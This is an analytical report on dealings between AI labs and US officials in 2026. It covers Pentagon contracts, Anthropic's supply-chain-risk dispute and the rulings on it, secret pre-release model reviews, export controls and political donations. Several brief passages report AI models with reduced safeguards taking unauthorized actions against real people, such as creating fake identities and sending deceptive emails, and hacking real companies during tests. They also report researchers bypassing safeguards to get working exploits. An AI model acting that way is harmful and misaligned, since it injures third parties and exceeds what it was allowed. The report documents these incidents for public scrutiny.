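The agreements go well beyond a sale of software. The labs share staff, forecasts and strategic advice with the Pentagon, which shares missions and plans with them. Outside scrutiny is poor. Warren, who sits on the Senate committee that oversees the Pentagon, complained in July 2026 that the only contract detail the department had given Congress was that lawful use on classified systems is permitted. She asked for the full terms, including any that officials had offered to other labs but not to Anthropic.

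The records contain no sign that a lab and an official agreed to escape the law or the courts. No released clause provides for political work or promises a lab protection from investigators. This is only weak evidence of innocence, since people who made such an agreement would be unlikely to put it in a procurement file. The contracts are much stronger evidence that the military and the labs depend on each other. The military rents technology it can't build, and the labs get access to military plans and personnel that their smaller competitors lack.

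Coercion may also partly explain some of the later deals. In February, the Pentagon sped up its talks with Google and OpenAI while threatening Anthropic with penalties for refusing the new terms. Fortune (2026) noted that Google could reasonably argue that refusing would expose it to serious legal and business risks. A lab that signs to avoid those risks is protecting itself, at least at first. OpenAI benefited from the timing, but it says it opposed the penalty against Anthropic and asked the government to offer every lab the same terms. Doing so would be odd for a company seeking an exclusive position.

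### Does having several suppliers disperse power?

By May 1, 2026, the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to put their technology on classified networks: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle and the startup Reflection. The Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* presents having several suppliers as protection against "vendor lock", or dependence on one of them.

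The Pentagon's contracts with several AI companies are a good reason to doubt that one company could lead a takeover. The head of a lab who threatened to withdraw a model would have less leverage if the military could switch to another. Private access to a lab's standard models is also worth less as a favor when its competitors supply similar ones.

As in the takeover scenarios, it works less well against a president, who can make the same demand of every lab. Altman predicted that at least one competitor, presumably xAI, would in effect tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want." According to a *New York Times* article that Warren cites, officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to give up its own limits.

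The eight suppliers also give the Pentagon fewer than eight alternatives. Some mainly provide chips or cloud computing, and Reflection had not publicly released a model when Warren wrote. (Warren also asked whether any official had communicated with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives about Reflection's award, but the question is not evidence that anyone did.) Switching suppliers is also slow. In October 2026, Toh and Mullins thought it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude.

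The military often uses AI labs' models through another company's software. Palantir owns the Maven Smart System, a platform that combines military and commercial data and uses language models from several labs to help choose targets. Palantir keeps its role when one lab's model replaces another's.

Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own ability to develop and oversee AI systems, especially the data they depend on. That would reduce the companies' hold over the military. But fewer people outside the government could then see how officials use the AI, so the government's AI work would need its own independent overseers.

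## What happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic's Claude was the first leading AI model on the military's classified networks. In February 2026 the company publicly refused to let the Pentagon use it for every lawful purpose, and within a week the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a security risk. Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from Judge Rita Lin's largely undisputed account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

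### From negotiation to ultimatum

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic gave them looser terms than it gave commercial customers, allowing, for example, offensive cyber operations. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose a target and launch a strike by itself. These limits existed only in the contract, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do. Despite these limits, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting.

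In fall 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing a new deployment on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), these uses would include the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the military switch to another supplier.

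The emails stayed polite, but the Pentagon later said it had been losing trust in Anthropic. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Press reports identified the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, wrote that the episode made officials worry that Anthropic might make its software stop working. Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use of Claude. Meanwhile, Amodei had published an essay calling for limits on AI weapons and surveillance in democracies, and newspapers were reporting on the talks.

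Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that threaten security, which can bar them from government work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. It is hard to see how he could have meant both threats, because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was essential. Amodei refused publicly on February 26.

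### The designations and the rivals' deals

Some reports date the designation to February and others to March because it happened in stages. At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave the Pentagon and similar users six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced on X that his department would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic.

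Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3, under two laws, and Anthropic received notice the next day. One of the determinations did not reach the company until March 19, according to Anthropic's (2026) appeal brief. The government's whole written rationale was a four-page memo that Michael finished three days after Hegseth announced the outcome. On March 5 the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

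xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of Anthropic's break with the Pentagon. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" and claimed that the Pentagon disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. That is a rival's accusation, and Lin's ruling does not depend on it.

### Who should set the limits?

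Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power" over military operations, and said the president and the American people should decide such things, "not unelected tech executives". He also had the practical argument that no commander would want to call a company for permission during an attack. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon also said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. If that is true, the dispute was more about who had the right to rule out a use than about any use the Pentagon had planned.

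Anthropic replied that it accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions and had never objected to a particular operation. It was refusing to supply Claude for a few uses it considered unsafe or undemocratic. Its lawyer told the appeals court that if Claude didn't meet the government's needs, the government could choose not to buy it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

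The Pentagon's argument is a good reason to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic for refusing. Anthropic's reply is strongest when the military can use another supplier. Until late February, Claude was the only model available on the most sensitive systems, so a refusal could have come fairly close to the veto Hegseth complained about.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two cases on March 9, because Congress requires challenges under one of the two laws to go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

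| | Judge Lin, California, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Measures reviewed | Trump's and Hegseth's orders of February 27, and the designation under a 2010 law | The designation under a 2018 law |
| Risk the law covers | "An adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Mainly to punish public criticism | Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
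| No chance to respond beforehand | Unconstitutional | Acceptable, because Anthropic could respond afterward |
| Outcome | Measures blocked | Exclusion upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin held that the 2010 law applies to covert acts, not to openly insisting on contract terms. She also found unconstitutional retaliation. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits for two years, and the record contains no mention of a supply-chain risk from before the dispute became public. Michael then wrote in a memo that the risk had increased partly because of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The day after the designation, he wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about a new contract.

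The Pentagon's process was also poor. The department's rules assign the risk assessment to its intelligence chief, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. The law also required Hegseth to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his six identical letters to committees did not discuss any. In court, the government stopped claiming that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. It also conceded that no law supported the order forbidding contractors to deal with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to use a different supplier.

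In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao interpreted the 2018 law much more broadly. They held that a company can "manipulate" its product without a bad motive, and that Anthropic does so by training Claude to refuse certain tasks. When Anthropic said it had no remote switch, the judges answered that the military will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic shapes each of them. On free speech, they pointed out that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon had hired the company and kept negotiating until Anthropic refused the contract term. Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces this part of the opinion.

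Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the neighboring words in the law, such as "sabotage", limit "manipulate" to deceptive and subversive acts. She concluded that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She did not address the free speech question because she had already decided that the law did not authorize the exclusion.

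The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower 2010 law. The disagreement is about motive, and the timing can't settle it, because Amodei's February 26 statement both rejected a contract term and publicly criticized the government. A contract dispute can explain why the Pentagon dropped Claude, but not why the federal housing regulator had to drop it too or why a defense contractor could not use it for unrelated business. Lin was reviewing those sweeping orders and the D.C. Circuit was not, so each court may have been broadly right about the measures it reviewed.

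The majority's worry about future versions is also reasonable up to a point. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, but tests can miss hidden behavior. But this is also true of models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the government conceded to Lin that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it was worried about. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case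 Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided whether to rehear the case by November 20. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own supply chain, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider measures.

### Did the ban work?

The ban removed Claude from the military slowly at best. According to press reports that Toh and Mullins cited in October, the military relies more on OpenAI than before but has struggled to remove Claude from critical systems. Some of those reports date from March, so the military may have made more progress since.

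Other officials wanted more of Anthropic's technology. In April the company announced Claude Mythos, a model it was offering for defensive cybersecurity, and discussed collaborating on it with senior White House officials. News reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California said that NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, which still officially considered Anthropic a risk. Lin had suspended Trump's order in March, and an agency might want a powerful tool even if it distrusts the maker. Even so, a government that seriously expected sabotage would be unlikely to give the NSA the company's newest model. Relations improved only partly. The government imposed export controls on Anthropic in June, and in September, a week after Lin's final ruling, Michael said that the company was still a designated risk, according to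 the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026).

Anthropic kept its two limits despite the ban, but refusing was costly. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but the March injunction kept that estimate from being tested. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, though by then the injunction was protecting the company.

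Some of the harm comes from uncertainty, because a cautious company may drop a supplier that the law allows it to keep. According to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told Lin's court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Yet after the September ruling, Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reported lawyers' advice that contractors should assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

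### What the dispute says about collusion

The dispute shows that AI labs and officials do not always want the same things. Officials asked Anthropic, a leading lab, for something they cared about, Anthropic publicly refused, and a judge then made the government explain its actions. The Pentagon tried to coerce Anthropic. Unlike Qwest's former chief, who made a similar claim about the NSA, Anthropic could support its complaint with the officials' own emails and posts.

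Anthropic remained willing to work with the military. It had already agreed to support intelligence analysis and cyber operations, and it was still exchanging contract drafts with Michael on March 4. Lin thought the government might well have made a quiet deal with the company after punishing it in public.

The rivals' deals are more worrying, though they aren't evidence of collusion either. OpenAI and xAI may have agreed with the Pentagon about who should set limits, or they may simply have wanted the business. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, so opinion inside those companies was divided. One lab's refusal delayed the Pentagon's access to advanced AI, but not for long.

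The September ruling could make AI companies less likely to refuse government terms in the future. The trade group CCIA warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that more kinds of conduct now count as a supply-chain risk, which leaves all contractors less certain of their position. A smaller lab, or one that depended more on government work, might not be able to afford to refuse as Anthropic did.

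We can't infer from a single case how often labs refuse, because there is much less of a record when officials quietly accept a refusal or labs quietly accept a demand. We also can't infer how Anthropic would respond to a secret offer that made it more powerful, since Hegseth was asking it to give something up. Anthropic may have expected its refusal to appeal to customers and recruits, in which case refusing served its interests as well as its principles.

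It also matters which court is right about the Pentagon's motive. If the Pentagon punished Anthropic for its contract terms, other labs have a reason to accept whatever terms officials propose. If it punished Anthropic for speaking out, they have a reason to keep their negotiations private, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether a lab had given in or struck a bargain.

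## Officials' early access to AI models and their power over releases

While the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over how the military could use Claude, other US officials were getting access to the leading labs' new models before the public did. In June 2026 those officials also began deciding who else could get the models. The government needs early access to find out whether a model is dangerous. But early access also gives officials exclusive use of the model for a few weeks, which would help an official who wanted to concentrate power.

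### The May agreements and the June order

In May, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI can evaluate the companies' models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*.

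Testers sometimes need a version of a model that the public can't use. A lab's safeguards make its model refuse dangerous requests, so the best way to learn what a criminal could do by bypassing them is to test a version with some safeguards switched off. That version would also be more useful for anything else the safeguards normally block.

President Trump's executive order of June 2 went further. An earlier draft had given the government up to 90 days with each model, and some in the industry wanted 14. The final figure was 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out this process:

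1. The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides whether a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" make it a covered frontier model. The tests are classified.
2. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, and the partners get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

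Officials get access to a model before the partners do, and the partners get it before the public, so the public could wait longer than 30 days. News reports often overlook this and describe the 30 days as the wait before public release.

*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes the NSA as the only federal agency able to test top models for dangerous abilities. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds software flaws would help it do so.

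The order calls for "appropriate" limits on how officials use the models, but leaves the details to a later framework. Another clause prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court. If an official used a model under review to plan a political campaign, the lab would need some other law or contract to sue under.

Taking part is voluntary. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that some officials had talked of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs. The order rules this out by stating that its section on frontier models does not authorize mandatory licensing.

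### The June restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI

Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed a license requirement on Anthropic under a different law. The requirement covered Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered to selected organizations, and Fable 5, a public version with more safeguards. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly told senior officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards and get the model to write working attacks on unknown software flaws.

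The June 12 letter required a license before any foreign person, including an Anthropic employee in the United States, could use either model. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone.

The legal basis for the controls was new. The department had said in three published opinions since 2009 that using software over the internet is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests it lacked that power. One of the rules cited in the letter is meant to keep technology from military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying it to every foreigner in the world. A customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, but the department lifted the controls a week later and may never have to defend them in court.

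The department lifted the restrictions in two stages. On June 26 it let "certain trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the partners at more than 100 companies and federal agencies, while *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) described them as a small group of cybersecurity firms.

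On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models. He kept the option of reimposing the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Anthropic also offered to give the government its frontier models before release and to assign research teams to the work. Bove points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that investors would worry about a product that officials could switch off.

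OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without a formal order. On June 26 it gave the model only to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. Officials had to approve users one by one, according to *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report in the Chinese business press. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote, "This isn't quite the process that we think is optimal". OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

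### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until August 1 to write the framework for voluntary reviews. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, but nobody has revealed what the companies asked for or what officials changed as a result.

On August 4 the White House briefed a group of companies that included those three as well as Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, and told them it would not publish the framework. Accounts differ on how wide the group was. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) cites sources who mentioned a variety of smaller companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites reporting that officials had mostly left out smaller and open-source developers.

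Some of the framework's contents leaked. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework applies to closed models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said that the framework defines neither term clearly. Officials want to review models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the models stay in a secure environment that logs who uses them and limits access even for the lab's own employees. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to be exempt.

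A White House official gave Axios little explanation for the secrecy, saying that the White House would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for the framework's publication in September. Before the August briefing, five Democratic senators had asked what standards officials were using to judge models.

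The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on September 1. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the government first released 132 pages that revealed very little. On October 30 it withheld another 30 records in full. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarizes the government's list of those records, which includes the seven-page framework itself, dated July 31.

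The government claimed that releasing the framework would damage national security, and cited the exemption for properly classified records. That claim is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the document was unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the official may have spoken imprecisely, and a judge could ask which was the case. The White House does not appear to have published the framework since.

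Most of the other withheld records are messages sent to AI labs between June 25 and September 17, naming the partners cleared for early access. Officials drew these names from confidential customer lists they had received. The labs therefore seem to supply the candidates, and officials choose among them. Early access could be worth a lot to a company that wants to fix its software before attackers get the same model.

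### The Super Intelligence Force

In October, Trump created an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Fortune, it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other leaders are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the government's personnel director and Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon.

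On October 15, the task force adopted a charter that gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force commissioned the president's science advisers to write a report on AI risks but did not discuss new laws or rules. It also warned companies that it would not tolerate late reports of incidents.

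Michael is to build the system through which labs report hacks, jailbreaks and similar problems. The government should have such a system, since several labs' models broke into real companies' computers during tests. But it will also give Michael, who was recently in a bitter dispute with one lab, an early look at every lab's failures.

### The request on cryptography research

In early December, *The New York Times* reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. According to *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the report relied on unnamed sources and neither side had confirmed it.

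The labs' joint statement of December 5, published by Anthropic (2026), confirmed that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. It says that they reported the weaknesses promptly and consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when". They restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods. The statement doesn't announce a pause or mention a request for one. It cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

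VandeHei reported the next day that the administration had asked for a pause, partly because officials feared that China would steal the work, but that it was unclear whether every lab had agreed. VandeHei also wrote that the administration had "rejected or pulled back several models" and compared the NSA's reviews to "a secret regulatory regime". That would go well beyond a voluntary process, but VandeHei names no models, and the claim might refer only to Mythos 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, whose restrictions were already public. On December 8 the NSA denied that it was slowing AI, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

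Two labs and some officials currently know about weaknesses in widely used encryption that everyone else can only guess at. An intelligence agency could use this knowledge to read other people's messages, as the CIA and its German partner did with Crypto AG's weakened machines. The innocent explanation for the secrecy is that publishing the details would help criminals read those messages too, before anyone could switch to safer encryption.

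The evidence so far favors the innocent explanation. On December 2 the NSA publicly urged organizations to move to newer encryption that the weaknesses do not affect, which an agency hoping to exploit the flaws for as long as possible would be unlikely to do. (It was less clear about the danger, describing "a significant threat" in its own notice but finding no immediate and widespread one in a joint notice with two other federal bodies, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026).) The labs' secrecy also seems to depend on how severe their findings are. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a simplified version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use.

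### Testing, leverage or a shared advantage?

Officials may have wanted to test dangerous software, gain leverage over the companies that make it, share an advantage with a few of those companies, or all three.

There is good evidence that the dangers are real. Besides the encryption findings, OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked the AI company Hugging Face. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June, intelligence agencies from the United States and its closest allies warned that AI-powered attacks on advanced systems were months away. A government that ignored this evidence would be negligent. A careful tester would also want the leaked rules on secure storage and logging, and the logs could help expose an official who misused a model if someone independent could read them.

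Security can justify keeping the tests and thresholds secret, because a lab that knew them could train its model to score just below the thresholds, but it doesn't obviously justify hiding how the government chooses partners or what officials may do with the models. The exemption for open-weight models is also odd, since nobody can recall them after release. Officials might reply that the best open models are months behind the best closed ones, and that most come from Chinese companies that would never submit them.

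The Anthropic episode is the best evidence of the government's leverage. Bove cites a *Politico* report that chief executive Dario Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. If those requests came before June 12, the government forced the company to do what it had declined to do. The controls then ended with promises about future models, backed by a threat to reimpose the controls. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University quoted by 高, calls the result a system of "soft compliance", in which a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides its model is a security risk.

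Officials do not seem to have used this leverage to win the Pentagon's earlier argument with Anthropic. The published terms cover only security, and Anthropic kept its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms in February, yet officials restricted its model too. They may have been improvising in response to a real threat. But every lab has now seen the government take a competitor's best product off the market by sending a single letter, and will probably take that into account the next time an official asks for something.

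The case for a shared advantage depends mostly on which companies were consulted. Three of the largest labs commented on rules that smaller ones have not read. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) describes fears that companies left out of the briefing will not volunteer for reviews because they know too little about them. Developers of open models told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". But an exempt developer can release a model whenever it likes, so the net effect on competition is unclear. Some companies that favor open models, such as Meta and Nvidia, are also very large and attended the briefing.

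The big labs don't behave as though they had arranged officials' early access and power over releases for their own benefit. Anthropic had to turn off its best models for more than two weeks, and Altman complained in public. Anthropic has also publicly called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models. A large lab might gain from such rules, but one that had a secret understanding with officials would have little reason to ask for a public law.

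These arrangements come close to meeting one of the conditions for collusion, since people outside the executive branch and a few companies have almost no way to review them. The evidence for the other conditions is weaker, and so far the arrangements look more like regulation by pressure than a bargain between partners. Officials get early access to models and the labs get permission to release them, but officials have gained far more power from this than the labs have. There is no public evidence that an official has used a model under review for anything except testing and defense.

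Officials could trade favors with AI companies under the existing rules. They could approve a friendly lab's model in three days and keep a rival's for the full thirty, or clear a donor's company for early access and leave out its competitor. Outsiders could not tell favoritism from caution. With lists of more than 100 trusted partners, economists could look for favoritism by comparing the partners' political donations with those of similar companies that officials left out, as Fotak and colleagues did with tariff exemptions. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that people can see and question its decisions.

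### The UK's AI Security Institute

In the UK, the main tester is the AI Security Institute, which the government set up in 2023 as a research body in its science ministry, not as a regulator. The institute gets privileged access to models. In July 2026, for example, it tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with important safety filters turned off. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, such as creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

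The institute published these results within weeks and disclosed its own part in what went wrong. So access with reduced safeguards doesn't have to be secret, though it is risky even when the testers have no political motive. The British government also has less to bargain with, because most of the labs it tests are American and it can't keep their models off the US market. The institute's closest American equivalent is CAISI, a civilian body that has published at least one evaluation of a foreign lab's model. The June order instead gave the head of an intelligence agency the power to decide which models count as dangerous.

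## Donations, equity offers and policy favors between AI companies and politicians

People who run and fund AI companies have become some of the largest political donors in the United States. According to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026), AI developers, executives and investors gave over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups ahead of the 2026 midterm elections. These groups include super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, and nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. The donations are mostly legal and fairly easy to trace, but it is much harder to tell whether the donors got anything in return.

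### What the law counts as a bribe

Federal law makes it a crime to corruptly give an official anything of value to influence an official act. The money doesn't have to go to the official, so a payment to a relative's company can count. But the Supreme Court held in 1999 that bribery requires an intent to give or receive something in return for an official act, so prosecutors have to prove that intent.

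The Supreme Court narrowed the meaning of "official act" in 2016, when it overturned the conviction of Bob McDonnell, a former governor of Virginia. McDonnell had accepted more than $175,000 in loans and gifts from a businessman and had arranged meetings for him. The justices ruled that an official act is a decision or action on a specific, formal matter, such as a contract or a lawsuit. They held that setting up a meeting, the kind of access many donors want, is not enough.

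Prosecutors must prove more when an alleged bribe is a campaign donation. In a 1991 extortion case, the Supreme Court required an explicit promise by the official in return for the donation, because otherwise any politician who took donations and then helped the donors might be a criminal. Lower courts have disagreed about how explicit the promise must be. Prosecuting a president is even harder since the Court's 2024 immunity ruling, which does not protect donors but restricts prosecutors' use of private White House records and advisers' testimony about official acts.

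### The Brockmans and the order against state AI laws

In September 2025, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., President Trump's main super PAC. *OpenAI's president is a Trump mega-donor* (Field, 2026) reports that this was nearly a quarter of what the group raised in six months. Fortune (2026) later reported that the Brockmans gave $25 million each, but other accounts describe a joint total. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening some states with the loss of broadband funding.

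OpenAI stood to benefit because it would rather follow one set of federal rules than many state ones. The public didn't know about the donation when Trump signed the order. On January 2, Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported on the filing that revealed it.

Brockman says he wanted to support AI and was not trying to buy a policy. He told *Wired* that he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE*. He wrote in a post at the end of 2025 that supporting AI does not mean opposing regulation, as quoted in 金融界's *AI巨头豪掷数千万美元布局美国选举* (2026).

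The main evidence for an exchange is the timing, which is weak evidence because the administration's policy predated the donation. Republicans had tried to block state AI laws in that summer's budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on July 1 to remove the provision. Trump called for a single federal standard later that month. The order also helped AI companies whose leaders had given him nothing.

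The order also did little for OpenAI at first. A president can't repeal a state law, and later in December New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most advanced models. Six months later, officials held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. If the Brockmans thought they were buying protection, they got little of it. They may have gained easier access to officials, but nobody has shown that they did, and under the McDonnell ruling access alone would not amount to bribery.

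Sam Altman gave far less. In December 2024 he planned to give $1 million of his own money to Trump's inaugural fund, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says Trump will ‘lead our country’* (2024). The next month he stood beside Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to $500 billion on data centers. Other technology companies and executives made similar gifts, and private investors were to fund Stargate, so the donation is probably better evidence that such gifts were customary than that Altman bought a favor.

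### Super PACs for and against regulation

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, supports candidates who want light regulation and a national AI law that overrides state laws. Fortune (2025) reported at the time that the group would align with the views of David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI and crypto. By the end of June 2026 its main super PAC had raised nearly $76 million. About $50 million came from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, and $25 million from the Brockmans.

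OpenAI has distanced itself from the group, stating in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it has never donated to a super PAC or a candidate and that the Brockmans acted in a personal capacity. This distinction is important for OpenAI's board, which did not have to approve the gifts, but less so for politicians, who know that Brockman works at OpenAI.

The rival network, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave its nonprofit arm, Public First Action, $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says neither donation can be used to influence any candidate's election, but Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the recipient as a group that backs candidates. Both descriptions can be accurate, because money for policy work may free other donors' money for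 elections. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Amodei also gave $1 million directly to a super PAC in the network.

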